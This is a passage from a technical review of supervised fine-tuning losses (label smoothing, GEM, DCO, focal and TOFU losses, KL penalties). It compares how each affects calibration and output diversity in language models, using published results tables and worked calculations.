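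Translation models trained from scratch do seem to get close to the optimum for label smoothing. Graça, Kim and colleagues (2019) found in *Generalizing Back-Translation in Neural Machine Translation* that smoothing moved about 7% of the probability to words outside the 100 most likely, which is not far from the optimum if they used the usual smoothing rate of 0.1. In one sample, their smoothed model correctly translated a sentence about a long saga full of surprises, then added a string of unrelated words, including the German for "scepticism", "fire" and "hydropower".

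The same paper comes closest to measuring diversity. Graça and colleagues estimated the entropy of the German translations of each English word. It was 2.91 for human translations, 2.93 for samples from an unsmoothed model and 3.13 for samples from a smoothed model, so smoothing raised variety above the human level. Excluding words with a probability below 10% reduced the smoothed model's entropy to 2.66, below the human level.

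In *DC-MBR*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2022) measured how label smoothing affects translation quality. They trained English–German models at several smoothing rates and produced translations both by beam search, which looks for a high-probability translation, and by drawing ten samples and picking the one most similar to the rest. The table gives scores from BLEURT, a learned measure of translation quality.

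| Smoothing rate | Beam search | Ten samples | Ten samples, temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 68.8 |
| 0.1 | 64.2 | 41.0 | 67.9 |
| 0.2 | 64.9 | 24.0 | 68.3 |
| 0.3 | 64.6 | 17.1 | 68.3 |

Label smoothing barely affects beam search, which never selects tokens from the low-probability tail. It makes sampled output much worse, but lowering the temperature recovers nearly all of the lost quality. Meister and colleagues saw the same pattern across a family of entropy-raising penalties. From their lowest-entropy models to their highest, BLEU fell from 26.0 to 1.5 with random sampling but stayed between 34.3 and 35.1 with beam search.

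Label smoothing may help when the sampler truncates the distribution. *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022) reports that turning smoothing off improved translations chosen from untruncated samples but worsened those chosen from top-p samples. This would make sense if smoothing preserves some good alternatives as well as adding noise, but the effect may not hold for open-ended text.

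### Calibration after instruction tuning

Nearly all the evidence on label smoothing in fine-tuned language models concerns calibration. Direct tests of its effect on sampled diversity, pass@k or instruction-following scores are hard to find. Klypa and Cherednichenko, for example, compared cross-entropy with four other losses but did not include label smoothing. The idea that label smoothing preserves output diversity in these models is therefore an inference.

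Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) ran the main calibration study, *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*. They fine-tuned three base models on three instruction datasets, with and without smoothing at $b = 0.1$, and tested them on multiple-choice questions. The table shows the results on MMLU, an English-language exam covering many subjects.

| Model | Training data | ECE, no smoothing | ECE, smoothing | Accuracy, no smoothing | Accuracy, smoothing |
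|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Alpaca | 0.134 | 0.094 | 57.9% | 59.0% |
| Mistral 7B | Tulu 3 | 0.096 | 0.028 | 60.0% | 60.3% |
| Mistral 7B | OpenHermes | 0.071 | 0.014 | 60.2% | 60.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | Alpaca | 0.113 | 0.073 | 63.8% | 63.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | Tulu 3 | 0.050 | 0.012 | 65.1% | 64.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | OpenHermes | 0.038 | 0.016 | 65.4% | 64.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Alpaca | 0.343 | 0.125 | 52.8% | 53.2% |
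| Gemma 2 2B | Tulu 3 | 0.341 | 0.020 | 53.3% | 53.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | OpenHermes | 0.353 | 0.016 | 54.1% | 54.2% |

Calibration improved in all nine comparisons, and overall accuracy never fell by more than 0.8 points. The largest fall on any single benchmark of the three was one point, on a set of easy science questions.

In a follow-up, *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how far label smoothing restores a model's original calibration. They tested base and fine-tuned models on GlobalMMLU, a 42-language version of the exam. These are the average calibration errors.

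| Model | Base | OpenHermes | OpenHermes, smoothed | Tulu 3 | Tulu 3, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.051 | 0.317 | 0.044 | 0.185 | 0.043 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.041 | 0.053 | 0.043 | 0.066 | 0.046 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.023 | 0.071 | 0.032 | 0.073 | 0.038 |

Ordinary fine-tuning made every model less well calibrated, and label smoothing undid most or all of this effect. Accuracy changed by at most 0.3 points. Calibration also worsened in languages missing from the fine-tuning data. In Yoruba, fine-tuning raised the models' confidence but not their accuracy, and smoothing on the same training data reduced this overconfidence.

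The results were weaker on MMLU-ProX, a harder exam in 29 languages with up to ten options per question. Fine-tuning without smoothing reduced Mistral's calibration error from 0.150 to about 0.13, and smoothing reduced it further, to about 0.11. For Llama fine-tuned on OpenHermes, smoothing reduced the error only from 0.159 to 0.153. Accuracy in the same run rose from 25.9% to 35.0%, a far larger gain than smoothing produced anywhere else, and repeated runs are needed before anyone relies on it.

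### What the calibration gains imply for diversity

The uniform part of the target can't directly explain these gains, because the tests compare only the answer options with one another. If the answer to a question is B, the smoothed optimum gives B a probability of 0.9 and A, C and D 0.00000078 each, so the model would still be almost completely confident in B relative to the other options.

Huang, Lu and Zeng offer a better explanation. They show that the smoothing term is close to the average gap between the highest logit and the others, so penalising it keeps the logits closer together. On new questions, this leaves more probability on the other options. The entropies in the multilingual study fit this account. They appear to be in bits, since some exceed the maximum for four options in nats. When they are converted to an effective number of options, Gemma's falls from about 3.5 to 1.9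 on GlobalMMLU after fine-tuning on OpenHermes without smoothing, but only to 3.2 with smoothing.

That is mildly encouraging for diversity, because the preserved probability was on plausible options, not random tokens. But raising the temperature also brings logits closer together, without retraining. Both studies' main results compare smoothing only with unsmoothed training, not with tuning the temperature after training, so they can't show that smoothing does more. (Averaging a fine-tuned model's weights with the base model's is another way to regain calibration.) More spread over exam options is also weak evidence about diversity in stories or solution methods, where several answers can be right.

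### Model size, vocabulary and memory

Huang and colleagues found that smoothing helped the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 much more than the versions with 3 billion and 1 billion. They attribute this to the final layer, which multiplies a hidden vector of $D$ numbers by a matrix with one column per vocabulary token. If the vector's entries and the matrix are bounded, so are the logits, and the entropy cannot fall below a floor that scales roughly as

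$$V e^{-\rho\sqrt{D}}$$

where $\rho$ combines the two bounds. A larger vocabulary raises the floor, and a larger hidden vector lowers it. On this account, a small model with a large vocabulary can't become very confident, so smoothing has little overconfidence to correct.

The observation is more convincing than the explanation. With $\rho = 1$, a hidden size of 2,048 and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the full bound is about $10^{-13}$ nats, which is too small to restrict anything. The floor matters only if $\rho$ is well below 1, and training can change $\rho$. Gemma 2 2B is also a counterexample. It has a vocabulary of 256,000 and a hidden size of only 2,304, yet it was by far the most overconfident model in the MMLU table. Huang and colleagues attribute this to its soft cap on the logits, but a cap limits how large logits can get, and by their own bound that should make high confidence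 harder to reach.

Large vocabularies also make the loss take a lot of memory to compute. For a batch of 8,192 tokens and a vocabulary of 256,000, a standard implementation stores about two billion logits. Memory-saving versions of cross-entropy avoid storing them all but often don't support smoothing, which needs the sum of all the logits at each position. Huang and colleagues wrote a GPU program that computes the logits in small blocks, adds each block to running totals and discards it.

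| Implementation, with smoothing | Memory | Time per loss and gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Standard PyTorch | 28,000 MB | 105 ms |
| Compiled PyTorch | 16,000 MB | 62 ms |
| Huang and colleagues | 1,164 MB | 73 ms |

Label smoothing adds almost no overhead to training. It uses the same amount of memory as the best unsmoothed method tested, and its running time is within 1% of that method's.

### A test on a real task

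In *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, An and colleagues (2026) tested smoothing on software tool calls rather than multiple-choice questions. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with smoothing rates from 0.03 to 0.2. Ordinary SFT reached 60.8% accuracy. Smoothing added about three points at best, and some rates lowered accuracy. Zhu and colleagues used greedy decoding, so the test did not measure diversity and would not have exposed random tokens in the tail.

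Their own method reached 66.3% with a soft target that depends on the context. A slowly updated copy of the model is given the demonstrated answer in its prompt and predicts each token of it, and the model in training learns to match the copy's probabilities. Where the copy was uncertain, the remaining probability went to words such as "mass" for "weight" or "get" for "create". At 41 positions where the demonstrated token was "Next", the most likely alternative was one of seven different tokens, depending on the context. Uniform smoothing would have given every alternative the same probability at all 41 positions.

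Even the better target preserved only a small part of this structure. At the uncertain positions, the original model's top five tokens held 88% of the probability before training, 10% after training with the better target, and 5% after ordinary SFT.

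## The game-theoretic loss GEM

Label smoothing gives "tea" and a fragment of computer code the same target probability. GEM keeps the target unchanged and changes which tokens lose probability when the demonstrated token (the label) gains it. Li, Chen and colleagues introduced the method in *Entropic Distribution Matching in Supervised Fine-tuning of LLMs* in August 2024, when GEM stood for "Generative and Entropy-regularized Matching". They rebuilt the argument around a two-player game for the version that appeared at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference.

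### Taking probability from one token

The published version starts from a simple prototype. If the label is not yet the model's most likely token, an update raises the label's logit and lowers the most likely token's logit by the same amount, leaving all other logits unchanged. The updates stop once the label is the most likely token. This removes both faults that Li and colleagues find in cross-entropy, which lowers the logit of every token except the label and never stops updating.

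The table shows the prototype applied to the earlier four-token example, with a learning rate of 1. It also shows cross-entropy and the finished GEM loss after five steps.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 (label) | Token 4 | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 1.28 |
| Prototype, final | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.498 | 0.092 | 1.19 |
| Cross-entropy, 5 steps | 0.067 | 0.060 | 0.840 | 0.033 | 0.61 |
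| GEM, 5 steps | 0.094 | 0.088 | 0.769 | 0.049 | 0.79 |

The prototype finishes after one step, but the final probabilities depend on the step size. With very small steps, it takes probability from the most likely token at the time and stops when tokens 1, 2 and 3 are almost equal at 30% each. Greedy decoding would then always pick the label, but sampling would pick it less than a third of the time. That might be fine for the opening of a story, but not for the last digit of a sum, where only one answer is correct.

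### The two players

Let $f$ be the model's distribution at one position and $p$ the distribution of labels in the data. GEM adds a second distribution, $q$, which determines where probability is taken from:

$$\max_f \; \mathbb{E}_{i\sim p}\,\mathbb{E}_{j\sim q}\bigl[\log f_i - \log f_j\bigr], \qquad q = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{j\sim\pi}[\log f_j] + \beta H(\pi)$$

The first player, $f$, scores well when labels are more probable than tokens drawn from $q$. The second player scores well by choosing tokens to which $f$ gives a high probability, with a bonus for spreading its choices. The setup resembles a generative adversarial network, in which two neural networks train against each other. Li and colleagues first tried a version with separately trained players and could not get it to work. In the final form, the second player has an exact solution and needs no training:

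$$q = \text{softmax}(\log f / \beta)$$

This is the model's own distribution at temperature $\beta$. For $\beta$ between 0 and 1, it is sharper than $f$.

During an update, $q$ counts as a constant. The derivative of $\log f_i$ with respect to the logit $z_j$ is 1 minus $f_j$ if $i = j$, and $-f_j$ otherwise. The two $f_j$ terms in the objective cancel, which leaves

$$\Delta z_j = \eta\,(y_j - q_j)$$

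The cross-entropy update has the same form, with the model's own probability in place of $q_j$.

Suppose the model gives the label a probability of 0.8 and a single alternative 0.2. Cross-entropy raises the label's logit by 0.20 and lowers the alternative's by the same amount. With $\beta = 0.7$, $q$ is about (0.88, 0.12), so GEM moves each logit by 0.12. If the model's probabilities are instead 0.99 and 0.01, cross-entropy moves each logit by 0.01 and GEM by 0.0014. The table shows how the size of these changes depends on $\beta$.

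| Probability of the label | $\beta = 1$ (cross-entropy) | $\beta = 0.7$ | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.000001 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0014 | 0.0001 | effectively 0 |

As $\beta$ approaches zero, $q$ puts all its probability on the model's most likely token, and GEM becomes the prototype. At $\beta = 1$, GEM is ordinary cross-entropy. The experiments use $\beta = 0.7$, which is much closer to cross-entropy than to the prototype.

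GEM never raises the logit of a token other than the label, so it avoids the main fault of the entropy bonus and label smoothing. Once the label is dominant, GEM also lowers the logits of good alternatives less than cross-entropy does. For example, when the label has a probability of 0.94 and a good alternative has 0.05, cross-entropy lowers the alternative's logit by 0.05, and GEM lowers it by 0.015.

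Before the label becomes dominant, however, GEM lowers the logits of strong alternatives more than cross-entropy does. In the four-token example, GEM's first step lowers token 1's logit by 0.46 and token 4's by 0.06, while cross-entropy lowers them by 0.40 and 0.10. After five steps, token 1 is 2.0 times as likely as token 4 under cross-entropy and 1.9 times as likely under GEM, so GEM narrows the gap between good and poor alternatives slightly more.

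### Handling whole answers

A game over complete answers would require an average over every answer $q$ could generate, which cannot be computed exactly with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and answers of up to 2,048 tokens. Li and colleagues tried to estimate the average from samples, but this also failed. They attribute the failure to the base model, which rarely produces an end token in the right place, so its samples run on, repeat themselves, and are hard to compare usefully with finished demonstrations.

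Their solution is to play a separate game at each token:

1. Run the prompt and the demonstrated answer through the model, as in ordinary SFT, to get $f$ at every position.
2. Divide the logits by $\beta$ and apply softmax to get $q$, with no gradient through this step.
3. At each position, compute the loss $-\sum_j q_j\,(\log f_{\text{label}} - \log f_j)$.
4. Average over positions and update the model.

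The logits are already in memory, so the method takes almost the same memory and time as cross-entropy.

This shortcut weakens one of the original arguments for GEM. The August 2024 version recommends the method partly because the model learns from its own mistakes, citing research on how children learn by exploring. But every prefix comes from the demonstration, so each mistake is only one token long. The model never practises continuing after a wrong token, so GEM teaches it no more about recovering from mistakes than cross-entropy does.

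The code also offers a variant that multiplies each term in the sum by a sigmoid weight, meant to shrink the update once the label's logit is well above the others. The weight hardly varies, because the code multiplies the difference in logits by 0.01 before applying the sigmoid. A token whose logit equals the label's gets a weight of 0.5, and one whose logit is ten lower gets 0.475. Halving all the gradients makes little difference with the Adam optimiser, which rescales them, so the published experiments by Li and colleagues, which use this variant, effectively test the plain loss.

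### Where the game settles

The main theorem describes the equilibrium. The update to every logit is zero when $q = p$. Since $q$ is proportional to $f^{1/\beta}$, this means that

$$f \propto p^{\beta}$$

The same distribution maximises

$$-D(f\,\|\,p) + \gamma H(f), \qquad \gamma = \tfrac{1}{\beta} - 1$$

which combines the reverse KL divergence with an entropy bonus. At $\beta = 0.7$, the entropy weight $\gamma$ is 0.43. If 90% of demonstrations give one answer and 10% another, the equilibrium is about (0.82, 0.18).

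Raising the data's probabilities $p$ to the power 0.7 and renormalizing is the same as applying a temperature of 1/0.7, or about 1.43. This flattens the distribution but keeps its ranking of answers. The theorem that Wang and colleagues use to justify CurioSFT's warmed teacher shows that no other distribution with at least as much entropy is closer to $p$ in reverse KL divergence.

Any difference between the optima of GEM and cross-entropy comes from the entropy bonus, not from GEM's use of the reverse KL divergence. At $\beta = 1$, where the bonus disappears, GEM's update is identical to that of cross-entropy, which minimises the forward KL divergence. If the model is flexible enough to match $p$, both divergences are lowest at $f = p$.

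That bonus can pull the model away from the correct distribution. If demonstrations continue "I like" with "coffee" 60% of the time and "tea" 40%, cross-entropy learns that split, while GEM settles at 57/43. The bonus also amplifies errors. If 1% of the demonstrations have the same wrong token at some position, the equilibrium gives that token 3.9%. If the mistakes are instead spread evenly over a thousand different tokens, those tokens get 24% in total. A model that reached this equilibrium would write noticeably worse than the people or models that produced its training data.

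### When each context has one label

The published theorem requires every token to have nonzero probability in the data. The August 2024 version stated the theorem for any distribution $p$, but this condition is necessary. Ordinary SFT data do not meet it, because a few tokens into an answer, most contexts occur only once in the dataset, so $p$ is 1 for the label and 0 for every other token.

With a single label, the update $y_j - q_j$ is zero only when $q$ puts all its probability on that label, which for any $\beta$ above zero requires $f$ to do the same. GEM therefore moves toward the same fully confident model as cross-entropy, and $\beta$ changes only how fast it does so. This conclusion is a deduction from the update rule, not a result from the paper.

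The difference in speed can be large. The table shows roughly how many steps a model takes to reduce the probability of a single alternative from 20% to a lower value, if the logits can move freely and the learning rate is 1.

| Probability left on the alternative | Cross-entropy | GEM, $\beta = 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 steps | 6 steps |
| 1% | 50 steps | 250 steps |
| 0.1% | 500 steps | 6,700 steps |

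Fine-tuning usually repeats each example only a few times, so a slowdown of this size could preserve considerable variety. The amount preserved depends on the learning rate and the number of epochs, and longer training should gradually reduce it. The prototype stops raising the label's probability once the label is the most likely token, but the loss that Li and colleagues train with does not.

A real network complicates this because it uses the same weights for similar contexts. Thousands of demonstrations might begin with "Sure" or "Here", and training on them is partly like training on many labels for one context. The theorem may therefore be a fair guide at common openings, but it is of little use for the middle of a long answer.

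### Results for Llama 3.1 8B

The main published experiment fine-tunes the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, then evaluates it on chat and on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems that OpenAI built to test Codex. The chat scores are estimated win rates against a reference model's answers.

| Measure | Cross-entropy | GEM |
|---|---|---|
| Average token entropy (nats) | 0.42 | 0.76 |
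| HumanEval, pass@100 | 75.5% | 82.5% |
| Chat win rate, best of 32 | 47.3% | 50.4% |
| Chat win rate, one sample | 24.5% | 24.9% |
| Code, one sample | 32.7% | 32.6% |
| Average loss on general benchmarks | 1.5 points | 0.3 points |

GEM raises the effective number of choices per token from about 1.5 to 2.1. Single answers are about as good as before, but GEM does better when a scorer or a test can choose among many answers, as one would expect if the extra entropy produces useful alternatives. In the earlier experiments with Llama 3 8B, GEM's lead in chat win rate grew with the number of samples, from 0.4 points with 4 samples to 1.2 with 8, 1.8 with 16 and 2.9 with 32.

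The same reward model chose the best of the 32 chat answers and then estimated the win rate, so extra variety could raise the win rate just by producing answers that the model's biases favor. The HumanEval result is stronger evidence because unit tests are harder to exploit.

The last row of the table compares each fine-tuned model with the base model on general benchmarks. GEM's scores drop less, which is consistent with its smaller updates, since these should preserve more of the base model's abilities. But a lower learning rate or fewer epochs would also make cross-entropy's updates smaller, so the result does not show that the form of GEM's loss is responsible.

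In the August 2024 experiments, GEM also predicted new text better than cross-entropy did. Perplexity on 1,000 held-out UltraFeedback answers was 3.48 after cross-entropy training and about 3.16 after GEM, whereas adding an entropy bonus to cross-entropy raised perplexity considerably. Putting probability on nonsense raises perplexity, so GEM's extra entropy can't have come mainly from that. The cross-entropy model was probably overconfident on unfamiliar text after three epochs.

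GEM's loss does not distinguish prompts with several good answers from prompts with one, and it flattens the next-token distribution for both. Li and colleagues plotted the most likely next tokens for three requests: a type of fruit, a single-digit number, and the next letter after "A, B, C". GEM's distributions were flatter for all three. They point out that "A" could also follow "C" if the sequence repeats, but most users would want "D".

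### The cost in instruction following

The two single-sample scores are the main published evidence that GEM teaches instruction following as well as cross-entropy does. They suggest that GEM does not lower the average quality of chat answers and short programs, but they do not separately measure whether the model follows particular instructions.

The August 2024 version tested this on IFEval, in a table that Li and colleagues left out of the published paper. IFEval contains about 500 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as writing more than 400 words. Its four accuracy scores average 43.7% for cross-entropy and 44.8% and 45.0% for the two GEM variants. Cross-entropy with weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks the model's weights slightly at each step, scored highest, at 45.2%. With so few prompts, these differences are too small to mean much. Still, the scores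 make it unlikely that GEM seriously harms a model's ability to follow instructions, at least under greedy decoding.

A flatter distribution does the least harm under greedy decoding. If the correct token's probability falls from 0.95 to 0.85, the greedy answer stays the same, but sampling picks a wrong token three times as often. Single-sample and greedy scores don't measure how often one of twenty samples breaks a required format, gets a known fact wrong or complies with a request that the model should refuse. These rates matter for an application that shows every user a fresh sample.

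### How much of the gain is noise?

The August 2024 experiments also tested methods other than cross-entropy and GEM. All the models in the table are Llama 3 8B fine-tuned on UltraFeedback for three epochs. MBPP is another set of short programming problems. The last column measures variety of wording as 100 minus the Self-BLEU overlap between 16 stories with the same title.

| Training | HumanEval, pass@100 | MBPP, pass@100 | GSM8K, majority vote of 32 | Story variety |
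|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 70.9 | 71.2 | 62.2 | 72.8 |
| With weight decay | 71.9 | 71.4 | 65.7 | 71.7 |
| With an entropy bonus | 74.4 | 73.5 | 64.4 | 76.1 |
| GEM, plain | 78.0 | 74.3 | 65.6 | 76.8 |
| GEM, sigmoid weights | 78.5 | 77.6 | 67.0 | 76.6 |

Although the entropy bonus put stray fragments into the answer about Atlantis, it achieves most of GEM's gain in story variety and almost half of its gain on HumanEval. It does this well because the sampler in these tests considered only the 50 most likely tokens and then applied top-p with a threshold of 0.9, which removes the unlikely tokens where the entropy bonus does harm. GEM's clearest advantage over an entropy bonus is that it doesn't need this truncation. In a separate experiment on maths training data, the bonus was roughly level with GEM. With 32 answers per problem, best-of-N accuracy on MATH was 58.5% for cross-entropy,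 59.6% with the bonus, and 60.3% and 60.1% for the two GEM variants.

Weight decay did not make answers more varied, probably because it barely shrank the weights. The run had about 1,400 steps with an average learning rate near 0.00001. If the optimiser applies the decay of 0.1 separately from the gradient, as is usual for language models, it shrinks the weights by only roughly 0.14% in total. Overconfidence comes partly from the growth of weights, as Dang and colleagues argue, but a reduction this small can't do much to prevent it.

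The 3.5-point increase in the GSM8K majority-vote score from weight decay is therefore odd. The most likely explanation is that two runs with nearly the same training can differ by that much. The two GEM variants are also almost the same method, yet after fine-tuning on code they scored 70.6% and 75.6% on HumanEval pass@100, and 58.7% and 65.2% on pass@10. Cross-entropy scored 65.9% on pass@100 in that experiment.

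There is good evidence that GEM increases output diversity, but the size of the effect is uncertain. GEM scored higher than cross-entropy on pass@100 in both code benchmarks, after both general and code-specific fine-tuning, and again in the published experiment with a newer model. Klypa and Cherednichenko, using other models and data, also found that models trained with GEM gave more varied answers. However, differences of five points on HumanEval can apparently arise by chance, so a single seven-point lead is less impressive.

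The published version adds a comparison with NEFTune, which mixes random noise into the token embeddings (the vectors that represent the input) during training. The noise makes it harder for the model to memorise exact prompts but doesn't change the loss. The demonstrated token is still the only target at each position, so training still pushes the model towards full confidence in that token.

Li and colleagues also varied $\beta$. Their discussion of the results reverses the effects of small and large values, but the loss shows that a smaller $\beta$ slows the approach to full confidence, which should leave the model's outputs more varied. At $\beta = 1$, the loss has the same gradient as cross-entropy, so any gap between the scores of the models trained with these two losses is another indication of noise.

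The team then repeated the comparison on models from 3 billion to 70 billion parameters and reported that GEM preserved more diversity across this range without a loss in downstream performance. The effect is therefore unlikely to be specific to one 8-billion-parameter model. Repeated runs at a single size would still be needed to show how large it is.

### GEM or a higher temperature

The paper's most important omission is a comparison with a cross-entropy model sampled at a higher temperature. Klypa and Cherednichenko prove that GEM's gradient equals the gradient of cross-entropy computed on logits divided by $\beta$. Training with GEM at $\beta = 0.7$ therefore means fitting the data at temperature 0.7 and then sampling at temperature 1. At the optimum, this gives the same result as training with cross-entropy and sampling at temperature 1.43.

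In the August 2024 code experiments, every model generated code at a temperature of 0.6. If the equivalence held exactly, GEM at 0.6 would match cross-entropy at about 0.86. The best temperature for Codex's pass@100 was 0.8, so 0.6 may have been too low for the cross-entropy model. Some of GEM's lead might disappear if each method were sampled at its own best temperature.

Some of it should remain because, as Klypa and Cherednichenko point out, fine-tuning stops long before the optimum, so the two procedures end with different weights. This could matter for the tail of the vocabulary. Sampling at temperature 1.43 makes every nonsense token more likely, as does CurioSFT's higher-temperature teacher. During a short run, GEM barely changes these tokens' logits from their base-model values, so it adds variety mainly among the tokens that training would otherwise have made less likely.

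Experiments on temperature also suggest that entropy alone is a poor target. In *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026), a model's continuations were as varied as its training data, by an entropy measure, at a temperature of about 1.9. But more of the generated text fell outside the range of the real continuations, and an independent language model gave it a lower probability than the training text. That temperature is well above 1.43, and the experiment did not involve GEM. A direct test would be to sample both the cross-entropy model and GEM on HumanEval at several temperatures from 0.6 to 1 and compare their best pass@100 scores.

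## Losses that limit confidence or the size of each update

GEM's β slows the approach to full confidence by the same amount regardless of how many samples the user will draw. Chen, Raventós and colleagues found that pass@k at large $k$ can fall over repeated epochs. They propose Direct Coverage Optimization (DCO), a loss that accounts for the number of samples.

Let $P$ be the probability that the model gives to the complete demonstrated answer, which is the product of its token probabilities. The chance that this answer appears at least once in $N$ samples is $1-(1-P)^N$, and DCO minimises

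$$-\log\bigl(1-(1-P)^N\bigr)$$

With $N=1$ this is cross-entropy. For larger $N$, the gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by

$$F = \frac{N(1-P)^{N-1}P}{1-(1-P)^N}$$

| Probability of the answer | Chance it appears in 256 samples | $F$ for $N=16$ | $F$ for $N=256$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 2.5% | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 1/256 | 63% | 0.97 | 0.58 |
| 0.02 | 99.4% | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 0.40 | effectively 0 |

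An answer with a probability of 2% will almost certainly appear in 256 samples, so making it more likely gains almost nothing, and the update shrinks to 3% of its usual size. With one demonstration per prompt, the optimum is still a probability of 1, as it is for GEM, but $F$ falls so steeply that training nearly stops soon after $P$ passes $1/N$.

Low confidence can help when a model can't tell which of several answers is right. Suppose that on some problems, answer A is correct 70% of the time and answer B 30%. With one attempt, the best policy is always to answer A. With two attempts, the best policy is to answer A 70% of the time, which solves 79% of the problems instead of 70%. With 16 attempts, the best split is nearly even, at 51 to 49. Chen, Raventós and colleagues prove general bounds on the best level of confidence, and these bounds fall as the number of attempts, $N$, grows.

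To find which training problems cause overconfidence, they also calculated how a step on a new batch of MATH problems would change the test loss for 256 attempts. Early in the first epoch, problems of every difficulty lowered this loss, but near the end of the epoch, the easiest ones raised it. DCO gives such problems the smallest updates, and when $F$ falls below a threshold, it replaces the example with another. Some of its benefit may therefore come from training on harder problems.

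### Gains with many samples, losses with one

When the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 gave only final answers to MATH problems, the best training $N$ was close to the number of samples drawn at test time. Models trained with a large $N$ did poorly with few samples, and the cross-entropy model did poorly with many.

For worked solutions, $F$ has to be computed from the probability of reaching the right final answer by any route, not the probability of one particular solution. A 300-token solution whose tokens average a probability of 0.9 has a total probability of about 2 in 100 trillion, so $F$ would be 1 and DCO would be identical to cross-entropy. Chen, Raventós and colleagues estimate the probability of a right answer by sampling, which takes extra compute because solutions must be generated during training. The table gives their results on MATH with $N = 64$.

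| Epoch | Loss | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cross-entropy | 4.3% | 30.2% | 51.2% |
| 1 | DCO | 5.0% | 34.2% | 55.3% |
| 3 | Cross-entropy | 9.0% | 41.6% | 61.7% |
| 3 | DCO | 8.3% | 42.6% | 63.1% |
| 5 | Cross-entropy | 9.9% | 40.9% | 60.9% |
| 5 | DCO | 7.8% | 42.8% | 64.3% |

After five epochs, DCO scores 3.4 points higher than cross-entropy with 64 attempts but 2.1 points lower with one, which means about a fifth fewer correct answers when only one is taken. The gain at 64 attempts falls to 2.6 points if the comparison is with the best cross-entropy checkpoint, from epoch 3.

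Formal theorem proving suits DCO better, because a proof checker can find a single correct proof among thousands of attempts. The team fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to write proofs one step at a time and tested it on MiniF2F, a set of competition problems in formal notation, with about 4,000 attempts per theorem. The model trained with cross-entropy proved 37.4% of the theorems, and the model trained with DCO applied to whole proofs proved 38.7%.

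A step-wise version applies $F$ to each proof step separately, with its own setting $N_{\text{eff}}$. This keeps the probability of a step from rising much above $1/N_{\text{eff}}$, so the model in effect explores about $N_{\text{eff}}$ options at each step. A particular four-step proof has a probability of about 1 in 4,000 when $N_{\text{eff}}$ is 8, which is just high enough to find by repeated sampling, and about 1 in a million when $N_{\text{eff}}$ is 32.

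The best setting was indeed 8, which proved 39.5% of the theorems, but settings of 16 and 32 did no better than cross-entropy. MiniF2F's test set has 244 problems, so the best setting's lead over cross-entropy was about five theorems. Combining five models, with settings from 1 to 32, gave a larger gain, proving 43.6% compared with 39.5% for the cross-entropy model with the same total number of attempts. Part of that gain may come from using five separately trained models, since the baseline drew all its samples from one.

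### Focal loss and TOFU

Focal loss applies a similar restraint to each token. It comes from image recognition, where it keeps easy examples from dominating training. For a demonstrated token with probability $p$, the loss is

$$-(1-p)^\gamma \log p$$

With $\gamma = 2$, the focal loss gradient is 3% of the cross-entropy gradient at $p = 0.9$ and 22% larger than it at $p = 0.1$. Klypa and Cherednichenko's TOFU (Tempered Focal) loss multiplies GEM's gradient by the focal factor.

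For Mistral 12B on short instructions, Self-BLEU overlap was 44.5 after cross-entropy training, 29.3 with focal loss, 27.7 with GEM and 21.2 with TOFU. Quality scores from a language-model judge changed little, from 4.2 out of 5 with cross-entropy to 4.0 with TOFU.

On maths, TOFU showed the same trade-off as DCO. Klypa and Cherednichenko describe its average success rate as unchanged or slightly lower, but for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on GSM8K it fell from 60.1% to 46.8%, while the share of problems with at least one correct sample rose from 81.7% to 88.0%.

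### A KL penalty to the base model

Another way to limit narrowing is to keep the fine-tuned model near its starting point. The usual penalty adds the KL divergence from the base model at each position:

$$-\log p_i + \lambda D(p\,\|\,p_{\text{base}})$$

Some versions swap the two arguments. The optimum for a single demonstration is then easy to state, because the model matches the target

$$\frac{y + \lambda\, p_{\text{base}}}{1+\lambda}$$

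where $y$ is 1 for the demonstrated token and 0 for the rest. This is label smoothing with the base model in place of the uniform distribution. Suppose the base model gives the label a probability of 0.2 and a good alternative 0.3. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the optimum gives them 0.73 and 0.10, and nonsense stays as unlikely as the base model made it. With the arguments in the usual order, the figures are 0.77 and 0.09.

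In theory, the penalty prevents complete confidence and protects the right alternatives, but its measured effects on entropy are disappointing. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, gave the penalty a weight of 0.5 and still saw entropy drop markedly after each epoch. Wang and colleagues measured an average entropy of 0.30 nats with the penalty and 0.31 without it, and the penalty made each training step take 16% longer.

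The choice of starting model may explain both results, because a KL penalty can only preserve diversity that the reference model has. Zhu, Xie and colleagues began with instruction-tuned models, which had probably lost much of their diversity already. Wang and colleagues began with a model whose entropy was only 0.15 nats, so penalizing divergence from it would, if anything, lower the fine-tuned model's entropy. A test on a base model with diverse outputs would be more informative.

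### Proximal SFT

Zhu, Xie and colleagues' own method, Proximal SFT, limits how far a token's probability can rise in a short stretch of training. They borrow the idea from proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm. Because SFT treats every demonstration as good, their objective simplifies to maximising

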